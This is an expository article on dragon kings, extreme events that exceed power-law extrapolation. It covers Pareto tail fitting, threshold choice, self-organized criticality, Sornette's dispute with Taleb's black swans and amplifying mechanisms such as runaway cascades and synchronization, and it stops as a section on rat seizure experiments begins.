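# Dragon kings: extreme events that exceed power-law extrapolation

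## Power laws and the extrapolation from small events to large ones

A dragon king is an extreme event that is far larger than the pattern of smaller events predicts, because of a mechanism that is not fully active in the smaller ones. Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich, proposed the idea in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009). He argues that many catastrophes, including stock market crashes and the sudden rupture of materials, are dragon kings and are therefore partly predictable. Others dispute this because a distribution without dragon kings can also produce one enormous event. The dispute is also relevant to failures of AI systems, since most recorded incidents are small and the worry is about very large ones.

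Researchers usually judge whether an earthquake, war, fire or financial loss is unexpectedly large by comparing it with a power law fitted to smaller events.

### The Pareto law and its exponent

An event's severity is its size on a chosen scale, such as deaths, money lost or energy released. The exceedance probability of a size x is the probability that an event is larger than x.

Some quantities stay close to a typical value and others do not. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, compares the heights of men, where the tallest on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, with the populations of American towns, where the ratio is at least 150,000. The severities of disasters behave like the towns. Above some threshold u, their exceedance probability often follows, at least roughly, the Pareto law, also known as a power law:

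P(X > x) = (x/u)^(-α), for x above u.

The tail exponent α measures how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Each tenfold increase in size divides the exceedance probability by 10^α, whether from $1 million to $10 million or from $100 million to $1 billion. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log P = α log u − α log x, so a plot of exceedance probability against size on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −α. Extrapolation extends this line past the last data point.

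(Newman and many others attach the symbol α to the probability density, whose exponent is larger by one. All values here refer to the exceedance probability.)

Sornette gives an α of about 2/3 for the energies of Californian earthquakes, about 0.7 for the number of victims in large identity thefts, and about 3 for daily changes in the Dow Jones index. For wars he gives about 0.4, while Newman, using a different tabulation of the intensity of past wars, finds 0.8. The exponent evidently depends on the data set and the way of measuring as much as on the phenomenon.

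Fitting a line to the plot by least squares, the obvious way to estimate α, works badly. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with α = 1.5, and a line fitted to their histogram gave 1.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, ran similar trials on 10,000 numbers. A line fitted to the cumulative plot gave 1.487, which was much closer but still differed from the true value by more than forty times the stated error.

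Maximum likelihood does better. It picks the α that makes the observed data most probable. For n events above u, the log-likelihood is n ln α + nα ln u − (α + 1) Σ ln xᵢ, and setting its derivative to zero gives

α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u),

with a standard error of about α̂/√n. In words: divide each event's size by the threshold, take the logarithm, average over all events and invert. This is equivalent to what statisticians know as Hill's estimator. On Newman's million numbers it gave 1.500, give or take 0.002.

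The formula gives a value of α for any data, including data that do not follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues argue that the most anyone can say is that observations are consistent with a power law. They tested 24 data sets that other researchers had conjectured to follow power laws and rejected the conjecture for some of them.

The analyst also has to choose the threshold u. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 procedures for doing so, which suggests that the choice is unsettled. A high threshold leaves few events and so a wide margin of error, while a low one includes ordinary events that follow some other law. The plot is often shallow at small sizes and becomes straight only at larger ones, so a low threshold makes the fitted tail too heavy. An event that really stands above the tail may then go unnoticed, as Wheatley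 and Sornette (2015) point out in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*.

### One extrapolation, worked through

Suppose a record contains 1,000 incidents that each cost more than $1 million, and the costs follow a power law with tail exponent α. Because $1 billion is 1,000 times the threshold, the expected number of incidents costing more than $1 billion is 1,000 × 1,000^(-α), or 1,000^(1-α).

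| α | Expected number above $1 billion | Chance of at least one | Size that one incident should exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 4 | 98% | $5.6 billion |
| 1.0 | 1 | 63% | $1 billion |
| 1.2 | about 0.25 | 22% | $320 million |

The last column uses Newman's shortcut for estimating the typical size of the largest of n events, which is to set the exceedance probability equal to 1/n and solve for x. This gives u × n^(1/α), so the largest event on record typically grows as the record gets longer, even if the underlying process has not changed.

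Changing the exponent by 0.2 multiplies or divides the expected number by four. When the fit uses all 1,000 incidents, the standard error of α is only about 0.03, and an error of that size moves the middle row's expectation to roughly 0.8 or 1.2. With 25 incidents, the standard error is 0.2, which is the gap between adjacent rows of the table. These standard errors cover only sampling error and assume that the threshold is right and that the power law holds over three orders of magnitude.

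### Infinite means and tapered tails

In the middle row, where α = 1, about 900 incidents cost between $1 million and $10 million, about 90 between $10 million and $100 million, and about 9 between $100 million and $1 billion. Each band has a tenth as many incidents as the one below it, at ten times the cost, so every band adds the same expected total of about $2.3 billion. Because there is no limit to the number of bands, the mean is infinite. With α = 0.8, each band adds about 1.6 times as much as the one below. With α = 1.2, each adds only 0.63 times as much, so the sum converges and the mean cost is $6 million. In general, the mean is αu/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and infinite otherwise.

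When a distribution has an infinite mean, the average of any actual record is still finite, but it does not settle. It jumps whenever a new largest event occurs, and it is a poor guide to the next sample.

No physical quantity can follow a power law to arbitrarily large sizes. Deaths cannot exceed the population, and losses cannot exceed the total value at risk. For earthquakes, Sornette and Ouillon (2012) explain in *Dragon-kings* that if the exponent α stays below 1, the rate of energy release grows with the observation time t as t^((1/α)-1). With α = 2/3, the rate grows as the square root of t, which over geological time would require ruptures that span the whole Earth and more. According to *General theory of the modified Gutenberg-Richter law for large seismic moments*, an infinite mean does not by itself imply an infinite release of energy or violate any conservation law. But an unbounded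 law would eventually produce individual earthquakes too large to be physically possible.

So the tail has to bend down somewhere. A common way to write this is the tapered Pareto law, which multiplies the exceedance probability by an exponential factor:

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(-α) × exp((u − x)/c).

The taper has almost no effect on the frequency of events far smaller than the corner size c, but events far larger than c almost never occur. The data are rarely sufficient to locate c, because the tapered and untapered laws differ noticeably only at sizes with few or no observations. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) defends the untapered law as a reasonable model of earthquake sizes.

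The 2011 Tohoku earthquake shows how badly a fitted bend can mislead. *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (Kagan and Jackson, 2012) examines the earthquakes recorded in that part of Japan from 1977 to 2010. The largest had a magnitude of 7.68, and a tapered law fitted to the record put the corner, the magnitude around which the law bends, at 7.8. A physical estimate, which compares the deformation at plate boundaries with what earthquakes release, put it at 9.3. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.15, about 100 times the fitted corner in seismic moment, a measure roughly proportional to energy. The fitted law made such an earthquake practically impossible, but it was rare and unremarkable under the physical estimate. With the corner well above 9, the ordinary line through the smaller earthquakes implies one of magnitude 9 or more every 300 to 370 years.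 When Kagan and Jackson included the new earthquake, the fitted corner rose from 7.8 to 10.97, while the physical estimate stayed at 9.3.

### The threshold theorem and its assumptions

Every extrapolation rests on an assumption, because there are no data in the range being predicted. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) makes this point about machine learning. Flexible models assume almost nothing about how the data arose, so they predict well between data points but poorly beyond them. For example, AI weather models generalize less well than physical models to record-breaking weather.

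Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest observations, offers a fairly mild assumption in exchange for a general result. Its threshold theorem does for tails what the central limit theorem does for averages. For a wide range of distributions, whatever the bulk looks like, the amount y by which events exceed a high enough threshold u approximately follows a single family, the generalized Pareto distribution:

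P(X − u ≤ y, given X > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξy/β)^(-1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a Pareto tail with α = 1/ξ, and choosing β = u/α recovers the law at the start of this section exactly. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes 1 − exp(−y/β), an exponential tail. A negative ξ gives a distribution with a finite maximum. (The preprint by Wheatley and Sornette has a minus sign inside the bracket, which would give the Pareto case a maximum too; the plus sign is standard.)

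The theorem narrows the possible tails to one family, but ξ must still be estimated from the data, and a small error in ξ causes larger errors the further the tail is extrapolated. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025), which analyzes output from climate simulations, fixes ξ at zero because the extrapolation is so sensitive to it.

*Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) describes the textbook form of the method, which assumes independent draws from one distribution that does not change over time. Real records often violate these assumptions. Belzile and Davison identify change over time and the clustering of large values as the most common complications. In their example of rainfall in Padova from 1878 to 2016, they used only data from July to September to limit seasonal effects. Over the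 period of an accident record, technology and reporting habits change, and one accident may set off another.

For dragon kings, the most important assumption is that all events come from one distribution, and the theorem supports it less than one might think. Suppose a second mechanism produces one event in ten thousand, all of them enormous. The mixture is itself a distribution, and the theorem may well hold for it, but only above thresholds so high that the second mechanism dominates. A sample of a few hundred events will probably contain none that large. A line fitted to the sample will then describe the first mechanism correctly but forecast the largest events wrongly, and nothing in the fit will reveal the error.

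### From one power law to one mechanism

Some physicists went further and took a single straight line as evidence of a single cause. The best-known theory of this kind is self-organized criticality, which Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. According to the theory, large systems of interacting parts that are pushed slowly and steadily settle on their own into a state in which a small disturbance can set off a chain reaction of any size.

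The standard illustration is a pile of sand. *Fractal Dynamics of Earthquakes* (Bak and Chen, 1995) describes sand falling on a flat surface one grain at a time. Once some spot becomes too steep, a grain slides, and it may stop, keep going or dislodge others. The pile steepens until the sand lost over the edges balances the sand added. From then on, avalanches of all sizes occur, and their sizes follow a power law. *Self-Organization of Complex Systems* (Paczuski and Bak) describes the activity in this critical state as "barely able to continue indefinitely", as in a nuclear chain reaction on the edge of running away. Putting up screens to stop the avalanches helps only for a while, because the slope adjusts and the critical state returns.

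Bak and Chen's model of an earthquake works the same way. Blocks joined by springs press against a rough surface while the force on each slowly grows. When the force on one block exceeds a limit, the block slips and transfers force to its neighbours, which may slip in turn. The earthquake is the whole cascade. *Statistical Physics Approaches to Seismicity* (2008) connects the sandpile with a saying that "large earthquakes are small earthquakes that did not stop." The saying fits the model because every cascade begins with one slip and follows the same rules, and how far it spreads depends on small details far from where it began.

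Bak and Chen also argued from the Gutenberg-Richter law, the power law for earthquake energies, that small and large earthquakes have essentially the same mechanism, since otherwise their relative frequencies would not obey a simple law. Records from the New Madrid seismic zone in the United States followed a power law over almost five factors of ten, and they attributed its upper limit to the short record of 167 years. They saw no reason why it should not continue to magnitudes 8, 9 and 10 over geological time. Paczuski and Bak argued similarly about extinctions, asking how else a curve could keep the same slope on all scales.

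*New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) sets out the argument that nobody can forecast large earthquakes if earthquakes of all sizes follow one distribution. Large and small earthquakes would then begin and rupture in the same way, so a large one would have no informative precursors.

Inferring a single mechanism from a single distribution is the weak step in the argument. A constant slope over many factors of ten in size is decent evidence against a patchwork of unrelated causes, each producing its own range of sizes. But it does not identify the cause, because, as Newman notes, many different mechanisms generate power laws. It is also evidence only about sizes with enough events to determine a slope, and the largest events, which do most of the damage when α is small, are too few for that. Bak and Chen knew of a rival block-and-spring model, by Jean Carlson and James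 Langer, in which very large events were more common than the power law allows. They rejected it on the ground that no such excess occurs in nature. Sornette, an early supporter of the self-organized view of earthquakes, came to think that the excess does occur in a significant number of systems.

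## What makes an event a dragon king

Sornette and Ouillon require a dragon king to meet both a statistical and a mechanistic criterion. The event must lie well above the tail fitted to smaller events, and a distinct amplifier must account for its size.

The citation counts of physics papers are one of the cleaner examples. Golosovsky and Solomon, whose study Sornette and Ouillon review, counted the citations of 418,438 papers published between 1980 and 1989. Papers with between 400 and about 1,500 citations follow a power law with an α of about 2.15, but those with more than 1,500 depart strongly from it. Chance dominates the growth in citations for most papers, but these few gained citations unusually fast, and their growth was strongly correlated over time. This growth pattern, along with the final counts, is evidence for a separate mechanism.

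The statistical part of the definition is not enough by itself, because a pure power law often produces one event far above the others. With α = 1, one sample in ten has a largest event at least ten times the size of the second largest.

An unusual cause counts toward making an event a dragon king only if it explains the event's size. Investigators can find something unusual about almost any disaster afterwards, and an unusual cause can have a modest effect. Ancey's work on extreme snow avalanches, which Sornette and Ouillon also review, describes causes that would explain an event's size. An avalanche may fill the hollows in its path or flatten the forest that would have slowed it, and so become extreme even after moderate snowfall.

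### From "king" to "dragon king"

The idea predates the term "dragon king". In *Stretched Exponential Distributions in Nature and Economy* (1998), Laherrère and Sornette ranked French urban areas by population and found that Paris stood far above the curve that fitted the others. They called this the "king" effect, a term from earlier work that alludes to a new king who kills the barons to avoid competition. Sornette later gave a different explanation of the word, that the fortunes of some royal families lie far beyond the power law that describes the wealth of their subjects.

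Also in 1998, Johansen and Sornette's *Stock market crashes are outliers* applied similar reasoning to drawdowns, the total falls in a price from a peak to the next trough. An exponential curve fitted the drawdowns of the Dow Jones index between 1900 and 1994 up to about 15%, but not the three largest. Their *Large Stock Market Price Drawdowns Are Outliers* (2001) extended the analysis to other stock markets, currencies and gold. Sornette's *Critical Market Crashes* (2003) used the term "outliers" for the largest 1 to 2% of drawdowns.

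To a statistician, "outlier" often suggests an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, that should be removed before estimating anything. Sornette wanted a term for an extreme event that is real and is the best evidence of a mechanism that the smaller events do not reveal. Sornette and Ouillon explain that "outlier" was abandoned to avoid this confusion. In 2009 Sornette joined "king" to "dragon", which suggests a different kind of animal.

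A "negative dragon king" is a largest event that is smaller than the fitted tail predicts, usually because there is a limit on event size. Extreme volcanic eruptions, for example, seem if anything slightly rarer than a power law implies, as one would expect given that the Earth's finite size limits how large they can be.

### Paris and the choice of comparison

Paris is the standard example of a dragon king, but its status depends on what one compares it with. Laherrère and Sornette did not use a power law. They used a stretched exponential,

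P(X > x) = exp(−(x/x₀)^c), with c below 1,

which bends downward on logarithmic axes, though only gently when c is small. Sornette argues that with the fitted c of 0.18 the curve amounts to a power law with α close to 1. That is true only for the smaller towns. The local exponent of the curve is c(x/x₀)^c. With the fitted scale x₀ of 7 inhabitants, it is about 1.0 at 100,000 inhabitants, 1.5 at one million and 2.3 at ten million. The curve therefore allows for far fewer giant cities than a power law with α = 1, and part of the gap between Paris and the curve comes from this bend. Pisarenko and Sornette's later tests, which can use a power law as the null model, single out Paris all the same.

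Whether an event counts as a dragon king also depends on the population it is compared with. Paris is a dragon king among French cities, but it is one of many very large cities in the world. When Laherrère and Sornette plotted urban areas worldwide, they reported an excellent fit and mentioned no dragon king. The definition of the unit matters too. They defined an urban area by continuous building, with no gap of more than 200 metres, because administrative boundaries gave spurious results.

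Sornette's proposed mechanism for Paris is centuries of centralized government, which made the city ever more pivotal. This explanation is plausible, though it was made after the fact. Comparisons between countries give it some support, since later tests find a dragon king in Britain (London) but none in Germany, which was long divided into many states. Laherrère and Sornette also marked China and India as kings among the world's countries, but proposed no amplifier for them. Both countries stand above the curve, so they meet only the statistical half of the later definition.

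### Three daily falls of 10%

Whether an event stands out can depend on how its size is measured. Sornette gives the simplified example of a market that falls by 10% on each of three successive days. In the Nasdaq index, a one-day fall of that size happens about once every four years, or on about one trading day in 1,000. If the days were independent, the probability of three such falls in a row would be one in a billion, or once every four million years. Yet many crashes at least that large have occurred around the world within a few decades.

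Sornette concludes that the days of a crash are not independent. For a short time, losses bring on further losses. A list of daily returns divides the crash into three unremarkable falls, and the distribution of daily changes in the Dow Jones shows no dragon king. If the analyst instead adds up the losses until the price rises again, the crash counts as one event, which may be far larger than the rest.

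The calculation shows that the daily falls were not independent, but large price movements tend to cluster even when there is no crash. Suppose a fall of 10% has a one in ten chance of being followed by another the next day. Three in a row should then happen about once in 400 years. If the chance is one in four, they should happen about once in 64 years. A crash is a dragon king only if it exceeds what ordinary clustering would produce, and the figure of one in a billion can't show that because it assumes independence.

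Analysts can also add up the losses in more than one way. In their early papers, Johansen and Sornette ended a drawdown at any rise in the closing price, however small. *Endogenous versus Exogenous Crashes in Financial Markets* (2002) introduced a version that tolerates small rises. Both definitions are reasonable, but an analyst who tries several has several chances of finding an outlier. Sornette holds that no single method can detect dragon kings and that researchers need "a battery of tools". Using several tools increases the risk of false positives unless researchers choose the tool before seeing the result.

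On 14–16 December 1999, an airport on the coast of Venezuela recorded 120, 410 and 290 mm of rain on successive days. The previous daily record since 1961 was 140 mm. Süveges and Davison fitted a model with three types of extreme rainfall: long wet periods, whose totals have a heavy tail, and two types of single-day event with a finite maximum. Sornette and Ouillon regard the storm as a dragon king because it belongs to the heavy-tailed type, while the other large rainfalls came from local convection. However, Süveges and Davison included the storm in the data they used to fit the model, so it helped define the heavy-tailed type to which it was assigned.

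### Hidden dragon kings

Some proposed dragon kings do not stand above the power law by any obvious measure. Shell models of turbulence, which replace a three-dimensional flow with nested spherical layers, each with twice the radius of the one inside it, provide an example. L'vov, Pomyalov and Procaccia compared the velocity fluctuations in different layers. If a single process produced all the fluctuations, the layers' distributions should coincide after rescaling. They did for small fluctuations but not for large ones. The large fluctuations were intense, bell-shaped pulses that travelled intact across several layers. A plot for one layer need not have a break or bump where these pulses begin.

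Hurricanes are a more familiar case. Peters, Christensen and Neelin found that the sizes of ordinary rain events follow a power law in many regions of the world. The largest events are rarer than this law predicts because the atmosphere can hold only a limited amount of water. If a dragon king must lie above the power law, there are none. But hurricanes differ from other rainstorms in how they work. A hurricane is a heat engine that draws energy from the warm sea surface, and its own winds speed up the transfer. It can last for days or weeks, whereas ordinary clusters of clouds soon fall apart. Peters and colleagues identified the hurricanes in a worldwide database by separate criteria. Where the distribution falls below the power law, the number of hurricanes decreases much more slowly with size than the number of other events, so hurricanes greatly increase the probability of the largest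 events.

Hurricanes therefore exceed the tail of other rain events without exceeding the extrapolated power law. This suggests that the statistical condition should compare suspected dragon kings with the tail of events that lack the special mechanism. To make that comparison, researchers must be able to recognize the mechanism without relying on the event's size, as meteorologists can for hurricanes. Where they can't, the dragon-king hypothesis is very hard to refute, because even a smooth distribution could contain hidden dragon kings.

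### The contrast with black swans

Sornette developed the dragon king concept in opposition to the black swan. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, call the concept a "frontal refutal" of the claim that black swans characterize most systems. In that view, as they describe it, black swans are the largest events in a power law that covers events of every size, and nobody can diagnose them in advance.

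Nassim Taleb's own definition of a black swan, in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, has three attributes. The event lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people invent explanations afterwards that make it seem predictable. The definition does not mention a power law, and it depends on the observer. Taleb writes that the black swan is "not an objective phenomenon" and gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators.

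Taleb also has a separate term, "Mandelbrotian Gray Swans", for extreme events that people can partly allow for. In the book's glossary, he gives earthquakes and stock market crashes as examples and adds that precise calculations about them are impossible. He is not entirely consistent, since in the prologue he lists the market crash of 1987 as a black swan.

Sornette's contrast is therefore unfair to Taleb's definition. An event is a dragon king because of how it arose and a black swan because of what somebody knew beforehand, so it can be both. A crash at the end of a bubble might be a black swan to everyone except an analyst who had diagnosed the bubble. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, defines black swans as "unforeseeable outliers", which is closer to Taleb's first attribute but still omits the observer.

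Taleb and Sornette disagree about prediction. Taleb advises people to adjust to black swans instead of naively trying to predict them, and he expects the future to become less predictable. Sornette and Ouillon consider this attitude dangerous, because nobody can be held responsible for a catastrophe that was a pure surprise. Taleb and Sornette both emphasize feedback. Taleb argues that the world contains more and more loops in which events cause further events, with arbitrary and unpredictable results, while Sornette thinks such loops make some catastrophes predictable.

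### From a departure to a warning

Sornette's argument for predictability has three premises:

1. Events that follow one power law share a mechanism.
2. An event far above the power law has a different mechanism.
3. That mechanism leaves detectable signs before the event.

Johansen and Sornette wrote cautiously in 1998 that outlier crashes are "probably" triggered by additional amplifying factors, and that signs of these factors "could" exist. By 2009, Sornette was writing that a separate population of extreme events requires an additional mechanism.

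Bak and Chen infer from a single power law that one mechanism produces events of all sizes. Sornette accepts this inference for systems in which every event lies on the power law, and he considers their largest events unpredictable. But hidden dragon kings show that two mechanisms can coexist without an obvious break in the distribution. Pooling data can also hide a second mechanism. Any single path has too few avalanches for statistics, so researchers combine those of a whole mountain range. Sornette and Ouillon point out that the combined sizes may follow a pure power law even if some paths have dragon kings. Volcanic eruptions as large as that of Toba, which produced 2,800 cubic kilometres of material about 73,000 years ago, lie on the power law fitted to smaller ones. Yet Main and Naylor note that some volcanic sequences have well-defined precursors that allow fairly precise warnings.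 So a power-law fit does not prove that the largest events are unpredictable.

The second premise does not follow from the first. It would follow if one mechanism always produced one power law, but block-and-spring models like Bak and Chen's are a counterexample. In simulations by Sachs and colleagues, the blocks obey the same friction law in small and large events. When the springs are stiff enough, the whole system sometimes slips at once, and these events lie clearly above the power law for smaller ones. Sornette and Ouillon classify them as dragon kings because the blocks synchronize. "Mechanism" must then mean a pattern of collective behaviour, which can change while the underlying rules stay the same. This reading is sensible, but it makes it harder to tell when two mechanisms are distinct.

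An event may also depart from a curve because the curve is wrong. *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* objects to the 1998 result because any data set can be called exponential except for some outliers. The objection is a little harsh, since Johansen and Sornette had a theoretical reason to expect an exponential. But their reason assumes successive price changes are independent, so the outliers may show only that this assumption fails, as in the example of the three-day crash.

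Even a real outlier may have a cause outside the system. Of the three outliers in the 1998 study, the crashes of 1929 and 1987 followed long booms, but the third coincided with the outbreak of the First World War. In 2002 Johansen and Sornette examined 49 outliers from stock, currency, bond and gold markets. They checked whether prices had risen faster than exponentially, with increasingly rapid oscillations, which they took as the sign of a bubble.

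| Classification | Outliers in all markets | Outliers in stock indices |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous: the pattern came first | 25 | 19 |
| Exogenous: no pattern, but major news | 22 | 10 |
| Part of the long decline in Japan | 2 | 2 |

The exogenous group includes the fall after Germany invaded France and the Low Countries in May 1940. Nearly half of the departures came without the pattern that was expected to precede them. The figure of 25 is also not evidence that crashes with internal causes give warning, because Johansen and Sornette used the pattern to define which crashes had internal causes.

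Some crises have both internal and external causes. Sornette (2026), in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, considers these mixed crises the most important class. A long internal build-up leaves the system fragile, and a small outside disturbance then sets off the collapse. Such an event could still be a dragon king, as long as amplification inside the system accounts for most of its size.

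The last premise, that a distinct mechanism gives warning, matters most in practice, and Sornette and Ouillon themselves limit it. If large events grow out of interactions among smaller ones, the smaller ones may serve as precursors. But if only the size of the system controls the large events, they may occur at random times, and one could estimate how many to expect per century but not when the next will come. In Amitrano's numerical model of rock under strain, by contrast, one can predict when the final rupture will occur, at least if one knows how the controlling conditions change, but not how large it will be.

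Another difficulty, described in Sornette's 2026 essay, is that some systems can shift to a new state without first becoming unstable. The usual warning signs, such as slower recovery from small shocks, appear as a system approaches instability. But when the parts of a system influence each other asymmetrically enough, a moderate shock can grow enormously for a short time and push the system into a new state, even though the system still passes the standard test of stability. In such systems, Sornette proposes looking for vulnerability in the pattern of couplings between the parts.

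## Mechanisms that amplify some events far beyond the rest

A mechanism that explains dragon kings must produce a few events far larger than the others and still leave the smaller ones in a smooth distribution. Several mechanisms do this in models. Experiments support two of them, synchronized firing in neurons and accelerating damage in materials under load, but only models support herding and condensation. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* also lists outside shocks, such as the meteorite strike of 66 million years ago, although this fits poorly with its definition of dragon kings as events generated within the system.

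### Cascades with a branching ratio above 1

The simplest model starts with one failure, and each failure independently triggers a random number of others. The average number triggered per failure is the branching ratio R. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) compares the model to dominoes arranged in a tree, where a falling piece may topple several others or none. Michio Otsuka applied it to earthquakes in the early 1970s. Francis Galton and Henry Watson had used the same mathematics a century earlier to study the extinction of prominent families, and David Hawkins and Stanislaw Ulam used it for neutrons in the Manhattan Project.

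If each failure triggers R others on average, the expected total from one initial failure is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. A cascade therefore averages 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Cascade sizes follow a power law only up to a cutoff and become exponentially rare beyond it. If a failure can trigger at most two others, the cutoff is about 1/(1 − R)², or 100 failures at R = 0.9.

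At R = 1 the cutoff disappears. Every cascade still dies out, but the sizes follow a power law with α = 1/2 and have an infinite mean. This only roughly matches real earthquakes, whose energies have an α of about 2/3. Corral and Font-Clos point out that the model has to be finely tuned to produce a power law at all. Runaway cascades don't require this tuning because they can occur at any R above 1.

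In a real system, a runaway cascade stops when it runs out of parts. Suppose that a network has 10,000 parts with random links, that each part has 1.2 links on average, and that a failure spreads along every link. R is then 1.2. Such a network contains one giant cluster of connected parts and many small ones. Let S be the giant cluster's share of all parts. A part lies outside the cluster only if none of its neighbours is inside, which has probability exp(−RS), so

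S = 1 − exp(−RS).

*How to calculate the main characteristics of random uncorrelated networks* plots the solution for a network of this size. Below R = 1, the only solution is zero. At R = 1.2 it is 0.31, so 31% of single failures occur inside the giant cluster and start a cascade that reaches all of it, about 3,100 parts. The other 69% start cascades that average about 6 parts. The chance of a large cascade equals the share of the network it reaches, as *Asymmetric disease dynamics in multihost interconnected networks* (2015) notes for disease outbreaks.

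| R | Failures that start a large cascade | Parts that a large cascade reaches | Average size of the other cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | – | 10 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 1,800 | 10.7 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 3,100 | 5.7 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 5,800 | 2.7 |
| 2.0 | 80% | 8,000 | 1.7 |

As R rises above 1, the large cascades grow and the others shrink, so the gap between them widens.

A power-law tail fitted to the small cascades predicts almost none of the large ones. Out of 1,000 separate first failures at R = 1.2, about 690 start small cascades, and about 90 of these reach 10 parts or more. Fitting those 90 by maximum likelihood gives an α of about 1.3. Extending that fit predicts about 0.1 cascades of more than 2,000 parts, but the model produces about 310. The danger can't be detected from the sizes of the small cascades either, because they have exactly the same distribution as in a system with R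 = 0.82, where no cascade can run away.

The first few steps determine whether a cascade grows large. A single failure has a 69% chance of leading only to a small cascade, so a large one can't be predicted at that point. Once ten failures are spreading at the same time, a large cascade is nearly certain, because the probability that all ten chains of failures die out is only about 2%.

*New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* counts a giant cluster as a dragon king. This applies the term loosely if R, the average number of failures that each failure triggers, is always 1.2, because every failure follows the same rule and every cascade has the same chance of becoming giant. The term fits better when R is usually below 1 and occasionally rises above it. The large cascades then occur only while R is above 1, and the rise in R is a distinct amplifier.

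The probability that a cascade runs away depends on more than R. If each failure has two chances to trigger another, each with probability 0.6, R is again 1.2, but 56% of cascades run away because the number of failures triggered varies less. The model also assumes that activity never returns to parts it has already passed through. This is reasonable for components that stay broken, but *Neuronal Population Transitions Across a Quiescent-to-Active Frontier and Bifurcation* criticizes the assumption as a description of the brain.

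### Threshold oscillators

A branching model treats each cascade separately, but in many systems the parts recharge after an event, so one event influences the next. A threshold oscillator builds up load slowly, discharges quickly when the load reaches a limit, and then starts again. Sornette and Osorio give the example of a fault that accumulates strain for hundreds or thousands of years and slips within seconds or minutes. They treat neurons the same way and, more loosely, investors who move in and out of a market. An isolated oscillator discharges at regular intervals. *Mapping Self-Organized Criticality onto Criticality* describes the behaviour of many coupled oscillators as a competition between synchronizing and desynchronizing effects.

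Two parts are enough to show the competition. Suppose each part discharges at a load of 100, gains 1 unit a minute, and adds 20 units to the other when it discharges. If the second part is at 85 when the first reaches 100, the first part's discharge lifts it to 105, and it discharges too. If both then restart from zero, they will reach the limit together in every later cycle. With a transfer of only 10 units, the second part would have risen only to 95 and discharged five minutes later, and the two would have kept discharging at different times.

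If the second part gains only 0.9 units a minute, it is at 90 each time the first discharges, and a transfer of 20 still makes it discharge too. If it gains 0.7 units a minute, it is only at 70, so the transfer is too small and the parts stop discharging together. Synchronization depends on whether the coupling can close the gap that differences between the parts create in each cycle.

Bak and Chen's earthquake model is a mechanical version with many blocks connected by springs. Static friction holds each block while its load builds up, and weaker dynamic friction lets it shed most of that load once it slips. The size of an event is the number of blocks that slip together. With soft springs, a slip passes on little force and most events stay small. Stiff springs pass on more force and hold neighbouring blocks close together, which keeps their loads similar. That is why simulations by Sachs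 and colleagues produced slips of the whole system when the springs were stiff enough.

Sornette notes that forest-fire models can also produce exceptionally large fires when sparks become very rare. Trees have time to fill in during the long gaps between fires, so the next spark lands in a forest that is almost entirely connected.

### The phase diagram of coupling and heterogeneity

Sornette combines these cases in a phase diagram, which maps how a system behaves under different conditions. The vertical axis is coupling, and the horizontal axis is heterogeneity, meaning differences between the parts, for example in their natural rhythms, thresholds or connection strengths. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* reduces the two axes to one ratio, coupling divided by heterogeneity.

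| Coupling relative to heterogeneity | Behaviour | Sizes of events |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Parts discharge almost independently | Mostly small |
| Intermediate | Cascades of many sizes | Power law in some systems |
| Higher | Cascades, with occasional bursts in which the whole system synchronizes | Power law and a separate group of very large events |
| Very high | Lasting synchronization, as in fireflies that flash together | One typical size |

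Dragon kings belong to the third row. The review describes them as the system's failed attempts to synchronize completely. In the fourth row, the largest events are routine, so they no longer stand out.

The diagram is qualitative, with no units on its axes, and Sornette and Osorio say that its boundaries depend on the system and how its parts interact. They adapted it from a model of coupled faults with random strengths. The diagram is flexible enough to fit almost any distribution after the fact, so testing it requires measuring or changing the coupling or the heterogeneity independently of the event sizes.

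A sandpile-like model by Gil and Sornette, which Sornette and Osorio set out in detail, shows how the third row can arise. Each location is at rest until the local slope becomes too steep, and then it becomes active. Activity lets material flow, which flattens the slope and eventually ends the activity. If material flows quickly compared with how fast a location becomes fully active, the avalanches follow a power law. If it flows slowly, locations become fully active before the slope has flattened, and their large swings strongly affect their neighbours. Runaway avalanches as large as the system then appear alongside smaller ones that still roughly follow a power law. This effect requires weak random noise, which corresponds to low heterogeneity.

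### Seizures at low and high doses

According to the diagram, stronger coupling should add a group of very large events to a power law. Nobody can adjust the coupling between geological faults, but drugs can change how strongly neurons excite one another. In *Epileptic Seizures*, Osorio, Frei and colleagues (2007) used such drugs to test the prediction on rats.

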